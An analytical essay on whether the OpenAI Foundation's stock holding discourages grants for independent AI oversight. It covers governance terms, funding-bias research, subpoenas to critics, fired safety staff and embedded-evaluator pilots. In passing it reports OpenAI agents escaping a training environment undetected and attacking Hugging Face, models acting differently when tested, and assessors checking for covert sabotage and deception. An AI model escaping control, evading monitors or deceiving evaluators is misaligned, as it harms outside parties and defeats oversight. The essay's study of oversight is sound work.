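The free support in clause 13 could be valuable for oversight, because outside evaluators often need deeper access to a model than ordinary customers get. If the Foundation and the company can't agree on what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The board could perhaps insist on free access for a laboratory it was paying to test OpenAI's models, although the clause doesn't mention grantees. Any access to advanced research must preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property, which gives the company a reason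 to object. The Foundation's board would settle that dispute, and nine of its eleven members also sit on the company's board.

The same clause lets the Foundation borrow the company's employees without paying for them. This helps a new organization with few staff, but people on OpenAI's payroll could end up advising on grants to the company's critics. The training in clause 21 has a similar weakness, because OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer joins outside lawyers in teaching the charity's directors when to put the charity first.

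The California agreement and the commitments that Delaware announced set no terms for grantmaking, such as a minimum payout, a share for independent oversight or a rule on who may decide a grant that affects OpenAI. The closest provision is clause 6, which obliges the board to carry out the Foundation's charitable purpose. An attorney general could use it against a board that gave almost nothing to charity, but it would be poorly suited to challenging the refusal of a single grant.

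Only the attorneys general can enforce the commitments. California can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both offices reserved the right to seek a court's help, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*. An applicant who thinks the Foundation rejected her to protect its stock can complain to either office, but the agreements give her no rights of her own.

### The coalition's objection, and the replies

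The Eyes on OpenAI coalition objects mainly to the overlap between the foundation's board and the company's. One of its leaders, Orson Aguilar, asked in the Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, called the two organizations "tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles".

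Bell compared OpenAI with California's nonprofit health insurers, which converted to for-profit companies in the 1990s. The state made them preserve their charitable assets for the public, and the money went to new institutions such as the California Endowment. Each had a board separate from the company that had produced its wealth. Such an institution can fund research on an insurer's failings without approval from anyone connected with the insurer.

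The officials answered such concerns mainly by pointing to control over safety. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said she had concentrated on putting the safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, keeping the nonprofit in control, and getting it fair treatment in the deal, including on price. She hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser for the review, but her announcement gave no valuation. The California agreement shows no comparable step. Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, promised to keep watching. According to Not For Private Gain, Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

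Safety was a reasonable ground for the attorneys general not to copy the 1990s conversions exactly. The Foundation can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, whereas The California Endowment had no power over the insurer's business. An exact copy would have given up that important power. But the safety argument doesn't address grants, which the attorneys general's published commitments leave to the Foundation's directors.

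OpenAI had already dismissed criticism from a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that petitioned California in April 2025. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. OpenAI later defended the overlap more specifically, saying that shared directors would "avoid fragmented governance" and help the mission and the business advance together.

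This argument has some merit. A separate board might know too little about the company to supervise it, and two hostile boards could paralyze each other in an emergency. But Kolter and Christiano already attend the company's board meetings as observers without being its directors, so a person can be well informed without sitting on both boards. The Foundation could also appoint entirely different people to run OpenAI Group and keep the power to replace them. Critics in the Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a large drugmaker and, they said, has a fully independent board.

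The argument about fragmented governance is even weaker for grants, because the company's directors need to coordinate with the Foundation on model releases but don't need to help choose its grantees. OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission, an advisory group, recommended separating the charitable mission more clearly from commercial pressures. The commission disbanded after delivering its report in 2025 and has no role in checking whether the Foundation follows the advice.

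## How the stake could discourage funding for oversight

The argument that OpenAI stock distorts the Foundation's giving doesn't depend on anyone there being dishonest. It goes like this:

1. The Foundation's future budget rises and falls with OpenAI's share price.
2. Some independent oversight lowers that price.
3. The people who choose the grants know this and give it weight.
4. So the Foundation funds less of that oversight than its mission warrants.

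Independent oversight here means evaluation, research, journalism, advocacy or regulation that can reach and publish conclusions unwelcome to OpenAI.

### Do the premises hold?

OpenAI agrees with the first premise, saying that its structure "directly links the OpenAI Foundation's resources" to the value the company creates. That link is hard to dispute over ten or twenty years, because nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock. But it is weak over the next year or two, because the Foundation gives away so little of its wealth that staff, cash and the board's choices limit its giving much more than the share price does.

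The second premise is harder to test, because OpenAI's shares have no daily price to show how investors react to a damaging report. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page by critics of the restructuring, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a training environment undetected and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general began an investigation, and the Federal Trade Commission later demanded documents about safety incidents. Altman cited safety as a reason for delaying the stock market listing. Yet in November investors paid nearly 50% more for OpenAI's shares than they had in March. They might have paid even more without the incident, but it didn't ruin the company's value.

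Vox reported in March that OpenAI had drawn criticism for fighting state AI legislation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor for stronger safety rules. Its leaders presumably expect the rules they oppose to cost the company more than the rules they request.

As for the third premise, everyone who chooses grants at the Foundation knows what it owns, but whether this affects their choices is the least certain part of the argument. They could protect the stake deliberately, or they could find reasons to prefer projects that won't upset people they work with. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity predicted, in comments to Vox, that the Foundation and the company are "never going to make a decision that is bad for the company". Vox also found that several of the Foundation's first grants went to members of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, which shows that the Foundation will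 fund some of its critics. But those grants were too small to threaten the share price, so they don't show whether it would knowingly accept a large financial loss.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't prove that the Foundation funds too little oversight. A donor with no OpenAI shares would ignore the effect on the share price and might fund more, but the Foundation's stock pays for medical research and other good work, so a conscientious director should give its value some weight. The Foundation funds too little if it gives too much weight to lost dollars or too little to the benefits of oversight. One reason to expect this is that a fall in the share price appears in the Foundation's own accounts, while the benefits of oversight go mostly to strangers, who won't know which accidents it prevented.

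Other donors could also fund oversight that the Foundation does not. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. Stan sees a problem in this, because independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on how highly investors value AI companies. A donor whose money came from Anthropic has no financial reason to avoid funding work aimed at OpenAI alone, but nearly all of these new donors would have the same conflict as the Foundation over work that might slow the whole industry.

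### What a grant does to the endowment

A simple formula gives the size of the Foundation's financial interest in a grant:

**Expected change in the endowment = change in probability × proportional change in company value × value of the equity**

The first term is how much the grant changes the chance of some event, and the second is how much that event would change OpenAI's value. For the third, the two hypothetical cases below use the value of the Foundation's equity at the end of 2025, $140.2 billion. All the other numbers in those cases are invented.

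| | Hypothetical 1: a costly rule | Hypothetical 2: a serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| What a $10 million grant does | Raises the chance of the rule by 0.5 percentage points | Lowers the chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points |
| Effect of the event on OpenAI's value | Down 5% | Down 50% |
| Calculation | 0.005 × −0.05 × $140.2 billion | −0.001 × −0.5 × $140.2 billion |
| Expected change in the endowment | Loses about $35 million | Gains about $70 million |
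| After the cost of the grant | Loses about $45 million | Gains about $60 million |

At November's valuation, the effects on the endowment would be about twice as large.

In the first case, the oversight grant costs the Foundation $45 million, while a $10 million grant for Alzheimer's research costs it $10 million. A board that counted every dollar equally would therefore want the oversight grant to do four and a half times as much good. In the second case, the Foundation gains more money from the oversight grant than it spends on it.

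A charity that spends so slowly would be wrong to count every dollar equally. At a payout rate of 0.9 percent, losing $35 million reduces the Foundation's giving by about $315,000 a year. If the board believes that AI will be most dangerous within the next decade, it should put a low value on money it wouldn't spend until long afterwards.

The Foundation would also bear only about a quarter of the loss. At the company's implied value of $539 billion at the end of 2025, the grant in the first case would cost OpenAI's owners a total of about $135 million. So the Foundation has a weaker financial reason than the company to avoid such grants. But nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board, where they have to consider the roughly $100 million that the other owners would lose.

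A single project can make an accident less likely and also strengthen the case for a costly rule. Suppose a laboratory that tests whether AI models help people make biological weapons has both effects. With the numbers in the table, the endowment gains $35 million before the cost of the grant. If the laboratory lowers the chance of an accident by only 0.05 percentage points, the gain disappears.

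Nobody can estimate such small changes in probability. A board could assume 0.03 points to justify rejecting the laboratory or 0.2 points to justify funding it, and no one could prove either figure wrong. A financial interest can easily influence a judgment like that without anyone noticing.

How much the stake could discourage funding depends on what the oversight is likely to change. Research on better safeguards and tests that find flaws before release, while OpenAI can still fix them, tend to protect the stock. But a public ranking that puts OpenAI's models last sends customers to its competitors. An investigation of the company's lobbying is unlikely to prevent an accident, so it has little financial upside for the Foundation.

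If the stake distorted the Foundation's grantmaking, the Foundation could still spend a great deal on safety. It would fund plenty of biosecurity and technical research, but little comparative testing, investigative journalism or advocacy for limits on AI companies.

### Rules for everyone and rewards for extreme growth

The first hypothetical assumes that the rule would cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent. That might be realistic if the rule applied only to OpenAI, because customers could switch to a competitor. If it applied to every developer, customers would have no better alternative, and OpenAI could pass more of the cost on to them. If the loss were 2 percent, the same grant would cost the endowment about $14 million.

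Some rules could even help OpenAI. An audit that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of OpenAI's revenue, but half the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million. If the rule kept out enough small competitors to raise OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the grant would add $7 million to the endowment. OpenAI asked California for rules that included independent audits and shutdown controls. The request may be sincere, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would welcome stricter rules.

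A legal limit on how powerful models may become would be much worse for the stock, even if it applied to everyone. OpenAI's valuation depends on investors' hopes of enormous growth, and such a limit could prevent much of that growth at all the leading companies. Foreign competitors might also escape it.

The warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, so a fall in the price reduces the payout only if the price would otherwise have passed that threshold. Suppose a rule slows OpenAI down so that its shares reach nine times their starting price instead of twelve. The Foundation's ordinary shares would be worth a quarter less, and its warrant would be worth nothing. If an accident cut the price from eight times the starting price to four, the warrant would lose nothing, because it would not have paid out at eight times either.

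The warrant can also make a gamble look attractive. For example, OpenAI might have to choose between proceeding carefully, with a certain ninefold rise in value, and racing ahead, with equal chances of an eighteenfold rise and total ruin. The ordinary shares have the same average value either way. The warrant pays nothing if OpenAI is careful, but has a 50 percent chance of paying a very large amount if it races. Anyone who cared about the mission would probably want OpenAI to be careful, since the ruin of a leading AI company could also involve a disaster for other people. Oversight that persuaded the company to slow down would serve the mission but eliminate the Foundation's chance of a payout from the warrant.

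At the end of 2025, the warrant's apparent value was only about a sixth of the Foundation's holding. For most grants, the effect on the ordinary shares matters more.

### How a funder can shape oversight

A funder can weaken oversight in less obvious ways than refusing to pay for an evaluation. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes several by comparing technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. Much of its evidence on tobacco comes from internal documents that lawsuits made public. Abdalla and Abdalla have no comparable collection for technology companies, and they don't claim that those companies set out to influence academics.

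Choosing which topics to fund may be the most powerful way for a funder to bias research. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer mounted, the tobacco companies created a body that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Distinguished scientists advised it, and by 1986 it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers, many of them good. But most of its money went to research, such as the basic science of cancer, that had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. The people choosing the grants, often lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous, but funded research on other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping pet birds. A scientist who looked at one of these grants might have found nothing wrong with it, because the bias was visible only across the whole program.

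The Foundation's research topics look much better than the tobacco council's. Zaremba's essay calls for independent institutions to evaluate AI models, which is roughly the kind of work the council avoided. The original pledge was narrower. Taylor promised money for "technical solutions to AI resilience", and Abdalla and Abdalla worry that technology companies encourage academics to treat social problems as technical ones. Zaremba's program goes beyond technical work, but his essay doesn't mention research on how AI companies lobby or govern themselves.

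The funder also chooses the grantees within a topic. Researchers already disagree about how dangerous AI is and how openly to publish their results, so a funder who wants mild findings can choose researchers who are already inclined to produce them. For example, one laboratory might report problems privately to the developer and publish a short summary, while another publishes every failure. Both do independent evaluation, but the second is a bigger threat to the stock's value. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report in The Intercept that Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt received advice on which AI ethics researchers his private foundation should fund. That isn't improper in itself, since every foundation has to choose its grantees, but it becomes a problem when the funder's wealth depends on what the grantees say.

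Grant terms can limit a critic even after the Foundation has chosen to fund it. So far the Foundation's published terms have been generous. PICO California, a member of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, told Chronicle of Philanthropy that its grant put no limits on advocacy beyond the standard ones for charities. An evaluator would also need other protections, above all the right to publish without the Foundation's approval and continued access to the models. *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022) cites earlier literature for the point that computing power and data can give a company influence, just as money can.

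Even if a grant has no conditions, the grantee may want another when it runs out. Imperial Tobacco used to sponsor an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty. It stopped after law students there helped bring charges against a drugstore chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Tofel (2026) warns newsrooms in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that technology companies have treated them similarly. He thinks Google largely withdrew its support for journalism after finding too little gratitude and growing support for regulation, especially in Canada.

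Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, counts $25 million in cash that OpenAI has given to American newsrooms over the past few years, including money from the Foundation's community fund. He trusts editors to stay independent of their funders and says he has seen them do it many times, but he thinks the temptation to avoid offending a funder grows with the amount of money offered. He asks newsrooms that accept OpenAI's money to disclose it and to invest in investigating the AI companies.

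This temptation also affects organizations that never receive a grant. Most applicants to the first round of the People-First AI Fund were turned down, and many may hope to succeed next time. A researcher who wants money from the Foundation might soften a public statement while an application is pending, or drop a proposal to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors' before the Foundation ever sees it.

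Applicants who believe that the Foundation protects its stock will censor themselves, even if the belief is false and its staff would gladly have funded them. An impartial grantmaking process can't fix this unless outsiders can see that it is impartial, for example because the Foundation has given a large grant to a well-known critic.

Funding mild critics can also make a company look more accountable than it is. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the tobacco council had supported, as evidence of the industry's good character. Members of the Partnership on AI, which several technology companies founded in 2016, complained that its nonprofits had no power and mainly gave the partnership legitimacy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that some critics made a similar charge against OpenAI's $2 million program for research on AI's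 harms, calling it "grantwashing".

The charge that the Foundation is buying credibility is hard to answer, because almost any grant to a critic could attract it, and refusing to fund critics would look biased. The best way to judge the charge is to compare the critics the Foundation funds with those it doesn't. It would be fairly convincing if the Foundation supported researchers who call for better safety tests but never those who want OpenAI to stop training larger models.

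### What research on funders has found

The best evidence that a funder's interests affect research comes from medicine. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding, and it combines their results where possible.

| Outcome in industry-sponsored studies | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
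|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | Not given |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means favorable results were 27 percent more common in industry-sponsored studies. If 50 of 100 independently funded studies favored a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

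Poor methods don't seem to explain the difference. On most of the usual checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies. Sponsored studies did better at hiding from participants and researchers who was getting which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can affect the outcome, including the choice of research question, which results are published, and how the report presents them. A company can, for instance, compare its drug with a weak alternative in an otherwise sound trial.

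Part of the gap could also arise without bias, because companies try to fund drugs that will probably work. The same explanation could apply to a later study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which examined 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry funding and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. These were among the most cited trials in medicine, and trials of successful drugs are more likely to be cited often, so both percentages are probably higher than for ordinary trials.

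Industry-sponsored research doesn't always find larger benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at animal experiments on whether statins, a type of cholesterol drug, protect arteries. The studies without industry sponsorship found larger effects. But 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favored the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference that could just about be due to chance.

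The effects may be smaller because a company loses money if an animal study misleads it into an expensive human trial, so it wants accurate results at that stage. OpenAI has a similar reason to want accurate tests before it releases a model, but much less reason to publish bad results afterwards.

The evidence on AI research is thinner. Abdalla and Abdalla examined the websites and CVs of computer science research faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52 percent) had received grants or awards from a large technology company at some point in their careers. Their list of 14 such companies included OpenAI. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 of 33 (58 percent). It rises to 32 of 33 when jobs at these companies and funding for graduate study are also counted.

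The data suggest that technology companies didn't single out ethics researchers and may simply have been paying for AI research in general. Among all AI faculty with known funding, 48 of 83 had received direct support, the same 58 percent as among ethics researchers. The funding of another 118 professors couldn't be determined, and the four universities are unusually wealthy and well connected.

A more basic limit is that the study measured who had received money and didn't examine what they wrote afterwards. It shows that researchers who could judge technology companies often had financial ties to them, but not that those ties changed any of their findings.

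### How much carries over to a charity

Cochrane's 27 percent figure is a poor guide to the Foundation's grants. A drug company often designs the trial, employs some of the researchers and analyzes the data, whereas the Foundation would normally pay an outside group that designs its own tests. The Foundation's directors also have no right to keep the profits if the share price rises, although some of its staff may own shares.

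The medical studies also measure bias only in published research, so their method can't count evaluations that never take place, which are the main worry about the Foundation. The tobacco council is a closer comparison in this respect, because it was a separate body that paid independent scientists and influenced the field mainly through what it chose to fund. But the companies behind it were trying to create doubt about a danger they had acknowledged internally, and there is no evidence that the Foundation has that aim.

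Two findings about sponsored medical research probably apply to the Foundation too. The medical studies found bias even where research met ordinary quality standards, so evidence that each of the Foundation's grants is well designed wouldn't show that its choices are impartial. Sponsored studies were also less likely to draw conclusions that matched their results, so readers of an evaluation the Foundation paid for would have good reason to check the data as well as the summary.

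Technology companies accept that a funder's commercial interests can cast doubt on the work it funds, at least when the argument helps them. Google once questioned the work of one of its critics, the Campaign for Accountability, because the group received money from Oracle, which had a commercial interest in harming Google. The same reasoning applies when a funder has an interest in protecting the company being scrutinized.

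### Why the stake might matter less than it seems

The Foundation's directors have a legal duty to put its mission ahead of financial returns. That should rule out the most blatant bias, such as rejecting an evaluator simply to keep the share price high, but it may not prevent subtler bias. Medical researchers have a duty to put patients first, but company-sponsored studies still tend to favor the sponsors' products.

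The Foundation and the company also have the same mission, and Taylor wrote that both would advance it. A director who believes that OpenAI's success is good for humanity could refuse to fund a damaging evaluation without thinking about the stock. Telling them to put the mission first wouldn't help. Robert Ross, who served on OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that inside the company "there's this epic struggle between mission and profit", which suggests that the mission isn't guaranteed to take priority.

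A second reply is that safety protects OpenAI's long-run value. The accident hypothetical supports this. An owner that plans to hold its shares for decades also has more reason than a short-term investor to pay for prevention, and the Foundation ought to be a patient owner because its warrant runs until 2040.

The reply is right about many kinds of safety work, but the Foundation can't lose more than it owns. An accident that halved OpenAI's value would have cost the Foundation about $70 billion at the end of 2025. If the accident were a pandemic, it could kill millions of people and cost the world trillions of dollars. A funder guided only by the long-run share price would therefore spend too little on preventing the worst disasters. OpenAI's valuation also rose after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that investors can forgive safety failures when a company is growing fast.

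The third reply is that the Foundation can correct OpenAI directly. If its Safety and Security Committee decides a model is dangerous, it can stop the release, which is faster than paying a laboratory to publish a report and hoping a regulator acts on it. This gives the Foundation an advantage over an ordinary donor. If direct control works well, some outside evaluations of OpenAI would add little, and the Foundation could reasonably spend more of its money elsewhere.

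But that is true only if direct control works well, and the Foundation already had direct control when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Report Card* says the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, one of its internal safety groups, shortly before the attack. The committee can stop only what it knows about, so it needs outside evaluators too. They can also test models from Google and Anthropic, which the Foundation has no power over. And if the committee fixes a problem privately, a hospital choosing between AI models won't learn that the problem existed. A published evaluation would let the hospital compare the models.

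## How OpenAI's evaluators and critics are funded and treated

If owning OpenAI stock makes the Foundation reluctant to pay for oversight, groups that oppose OpenAI or publish damaging findings about it should have trouble getting Foundation grants. Few cases that could test this are public so far. The Foundation has funded several members of the coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring. It has announced no grant to a group that tests OpenAI's models, or to one known mainly for seeking binding limits on AI companies.

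### Grants to critics

PICO California, which organizes religious congregations and community groups, belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. The Foundation gave PICO a $450,000 grant in December 2025. This is good evidence against the simplest accusation, that the Foundation refuses to fund anyone who opposes OpenAI.

But the restructuring had closed five weeks earlier, so PICO could no longer stop it. PICO also doesn't test AI models, and it was unlikely to publish anything that would send OpenAI's customers to a competitor.

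The Philadelphia Inquirer printed Robert Weissman's criticism of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2025. The following year, the Foundation funded the newspaper's owner, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism. This is a small point in the Foundation's favor, though the grant pays for training reporters to use AI, not for investigating AI companies.

If the grants from OpenAI's nonprofit to the Center for AI Safety that Kindora lists for 2024 and 2025 are real, they would be a stronger example. In 2024 the center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have put binding safety duties on the largest AI developers, and OpenAI opposed it. But any 2024 grant came before the nonprofit owned a quarter of the company, so it is weak evidence of how the stake affects grantmaking.

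The Foundation has not announced a grant to any of the best-known groups that evaluate AI models, but this doesn't show that it turned them down. It had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by early November, so some of these groups may have received one. Others may never have applied. Some may also have refused the Foundation's money, since a group that takes no payment from AI companies could reasonably decide that money from OpenAI shares is too similar.

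A rejected applicant with documents, or a former employee who had seen the decisions, could provide much better evidence of bias, but neither appears to have come forward.

### The 2025 subpoenas

In the months before the restructuring closed, OpenAI's lawyers treated some of the company's critics much more harshly. NBC News reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including the San Francisco Foundation, which belongs to the same coalition as PICO California; Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation; and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

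A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. In an American lawsuit, lawyers can send one to people outside the case without first asking a judge. If the recipient objects, the sender has to ask a court to enforce it. Either way, the recipient usually needs a lawyer, which is a serious expense for an organization with a handful of employees.

OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its defense against Musk's lawsuit. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered one to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. By his account, OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then promoting SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and OpenAI also asked for Encode's communications about it. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate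 its critics and imply that Musk was behind all of them.

Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked him to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. He wrote that he would have been happy to tell the company that Musk didn't fund him if it had asked. He later said insurers had refused to cover his organization because of the dispute.

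OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company, and that subpoenas were to be expected in litigation.

Kwon's explanation justifies asking Encode who paid for its brief, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state law or the names of journalists who had talked to The Midas Project. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

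The company's lawyers and executives were responsible for the subpoenas. The nonprofit was also a defendant in Musk's case, but it had not yet appointed the people who now run its grant programs, and there is no evidence that any of them took part. So the subpoenas don't show how the Foundation treats applicants.

Applicants may still be more likely to censor themselves, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also oversee the company that sent the subpoenas.

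### Altman's promise to outside evaluators

Evaluators depend on OpenAI for access as well as money. An outside group can test a public version of ChatGPT without permission, but it can't see how OpenAI trained the model or the results of the company's own tests.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models to test. OpenAI says that before it released GPT-5, outside groups checked whether the model deceived people or evaded oversight, how well it worked on its own over long periods, and whether it could help with biological lab work or cyberattacks.

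Testing of this kind may come too late. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company long before its public release. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors its models properly, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test.

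Apollo proposed embedding evaluators in the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic had already promised to do this, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would too, giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

Within ten days OpenAI had published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because attackers could exploit an unfixed flaw. But the delay also gives OpenAI some influence over when bad news appears, which could be valuable to a company selling shares.

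### The three dismissals

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The newspaper said the case involved alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that two of the three, Korbak and Balesni, had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The attack was an embarrassing recent failure for OpenAI, which had asked METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, to audit the incident independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

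The parties give different reasons for the dismissals:

| | Stated reason | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The three mishandled sensitive information and broke clear policies | All three deny misconduct |
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR | He says talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email | She says OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and that she later asked the IT staff to remove it |

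In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to The Information about whether OpenAI could still monitor its latest Astra model. They wrote that the dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

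OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that the company denied punishing anyone for raising the alarm about AI.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee could break reasonable rules while trying to help an auditor. But dismissing an auditor's main contact without publicly explaining what he did wrong may make his former colleagues afraid to tell auditors anything useful, even if the dismissal was justified. Wang said the message to OpenAI's staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups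 "could be next".

The letter went to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others, so some of the Foundation's directors have received a direct request to protect outside auditors' access. The committee could act on this request without making a grant.

### What the embedded assessors may do

On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organizations, including METR, which the researchers had feared it would drop. They had more reason to worry about limited access.

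OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the assessors' announcements describe the scope of each pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and discusses parts of them.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Plans for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Two reports on its methods, conclusions and limits |
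| Goodfire | What happens inside models as OpenAI trains them | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Bad behavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards; later, OpenAI's monitoring systems | Findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A report on released models only |

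OpenAI selected the training run, and METR can't switch to a different one, but it can set its own priorities within that run. It will use saved versions of the model and records of what the model did to look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. This is much more than an outside tester could do with the finished product.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest funding terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no payment for its six-week pilot, which was due to start in early December. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. The Foundation has no announced role in paying for any of the four pilots.

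OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Its protocols for the pilots also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually stops an assessor from working for the company for some time after the assessment. This makes sense because an assessor who hopes for a well-paid job at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient.

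Goodfire's case is harder to handle with rules for individual employees. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that OpenAI might one day buy still has an unusual relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's pilot looks a lot like contract work.

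**Publication.** Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a large gap, because Apollo and others have argued that some of the worst risks arise before a model is released.

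Apollo's terms on redactions are similar. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply if, for example, an engineer told Apollo that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for three days. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

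Both groups insisted on the right to describe such limits in public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called this an essential part of the agreement, and Transluce will report which access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Such disclosure makes it harder for OpenAI to present a restricted assessment as proof that nothing is wrong. Readers still have to notice the limits, though, and a headline reporting that assessors found no serious problem may omit them.

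If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. The committee will receive the unredacted report.

So the Foundation has a direct role in these assessments, even though it isn't known to fund them. This role is better protected from the conflict of interest than its grantmaking, because the mission-only rule applies to the committee's decisions. The committee's members can demand changes at OpenAI based on findings the public never sees, but customers, legislators and other researchers will have to rely on the redacted version.

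### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several researchers who think the pilots fall well short of what Altman promised.

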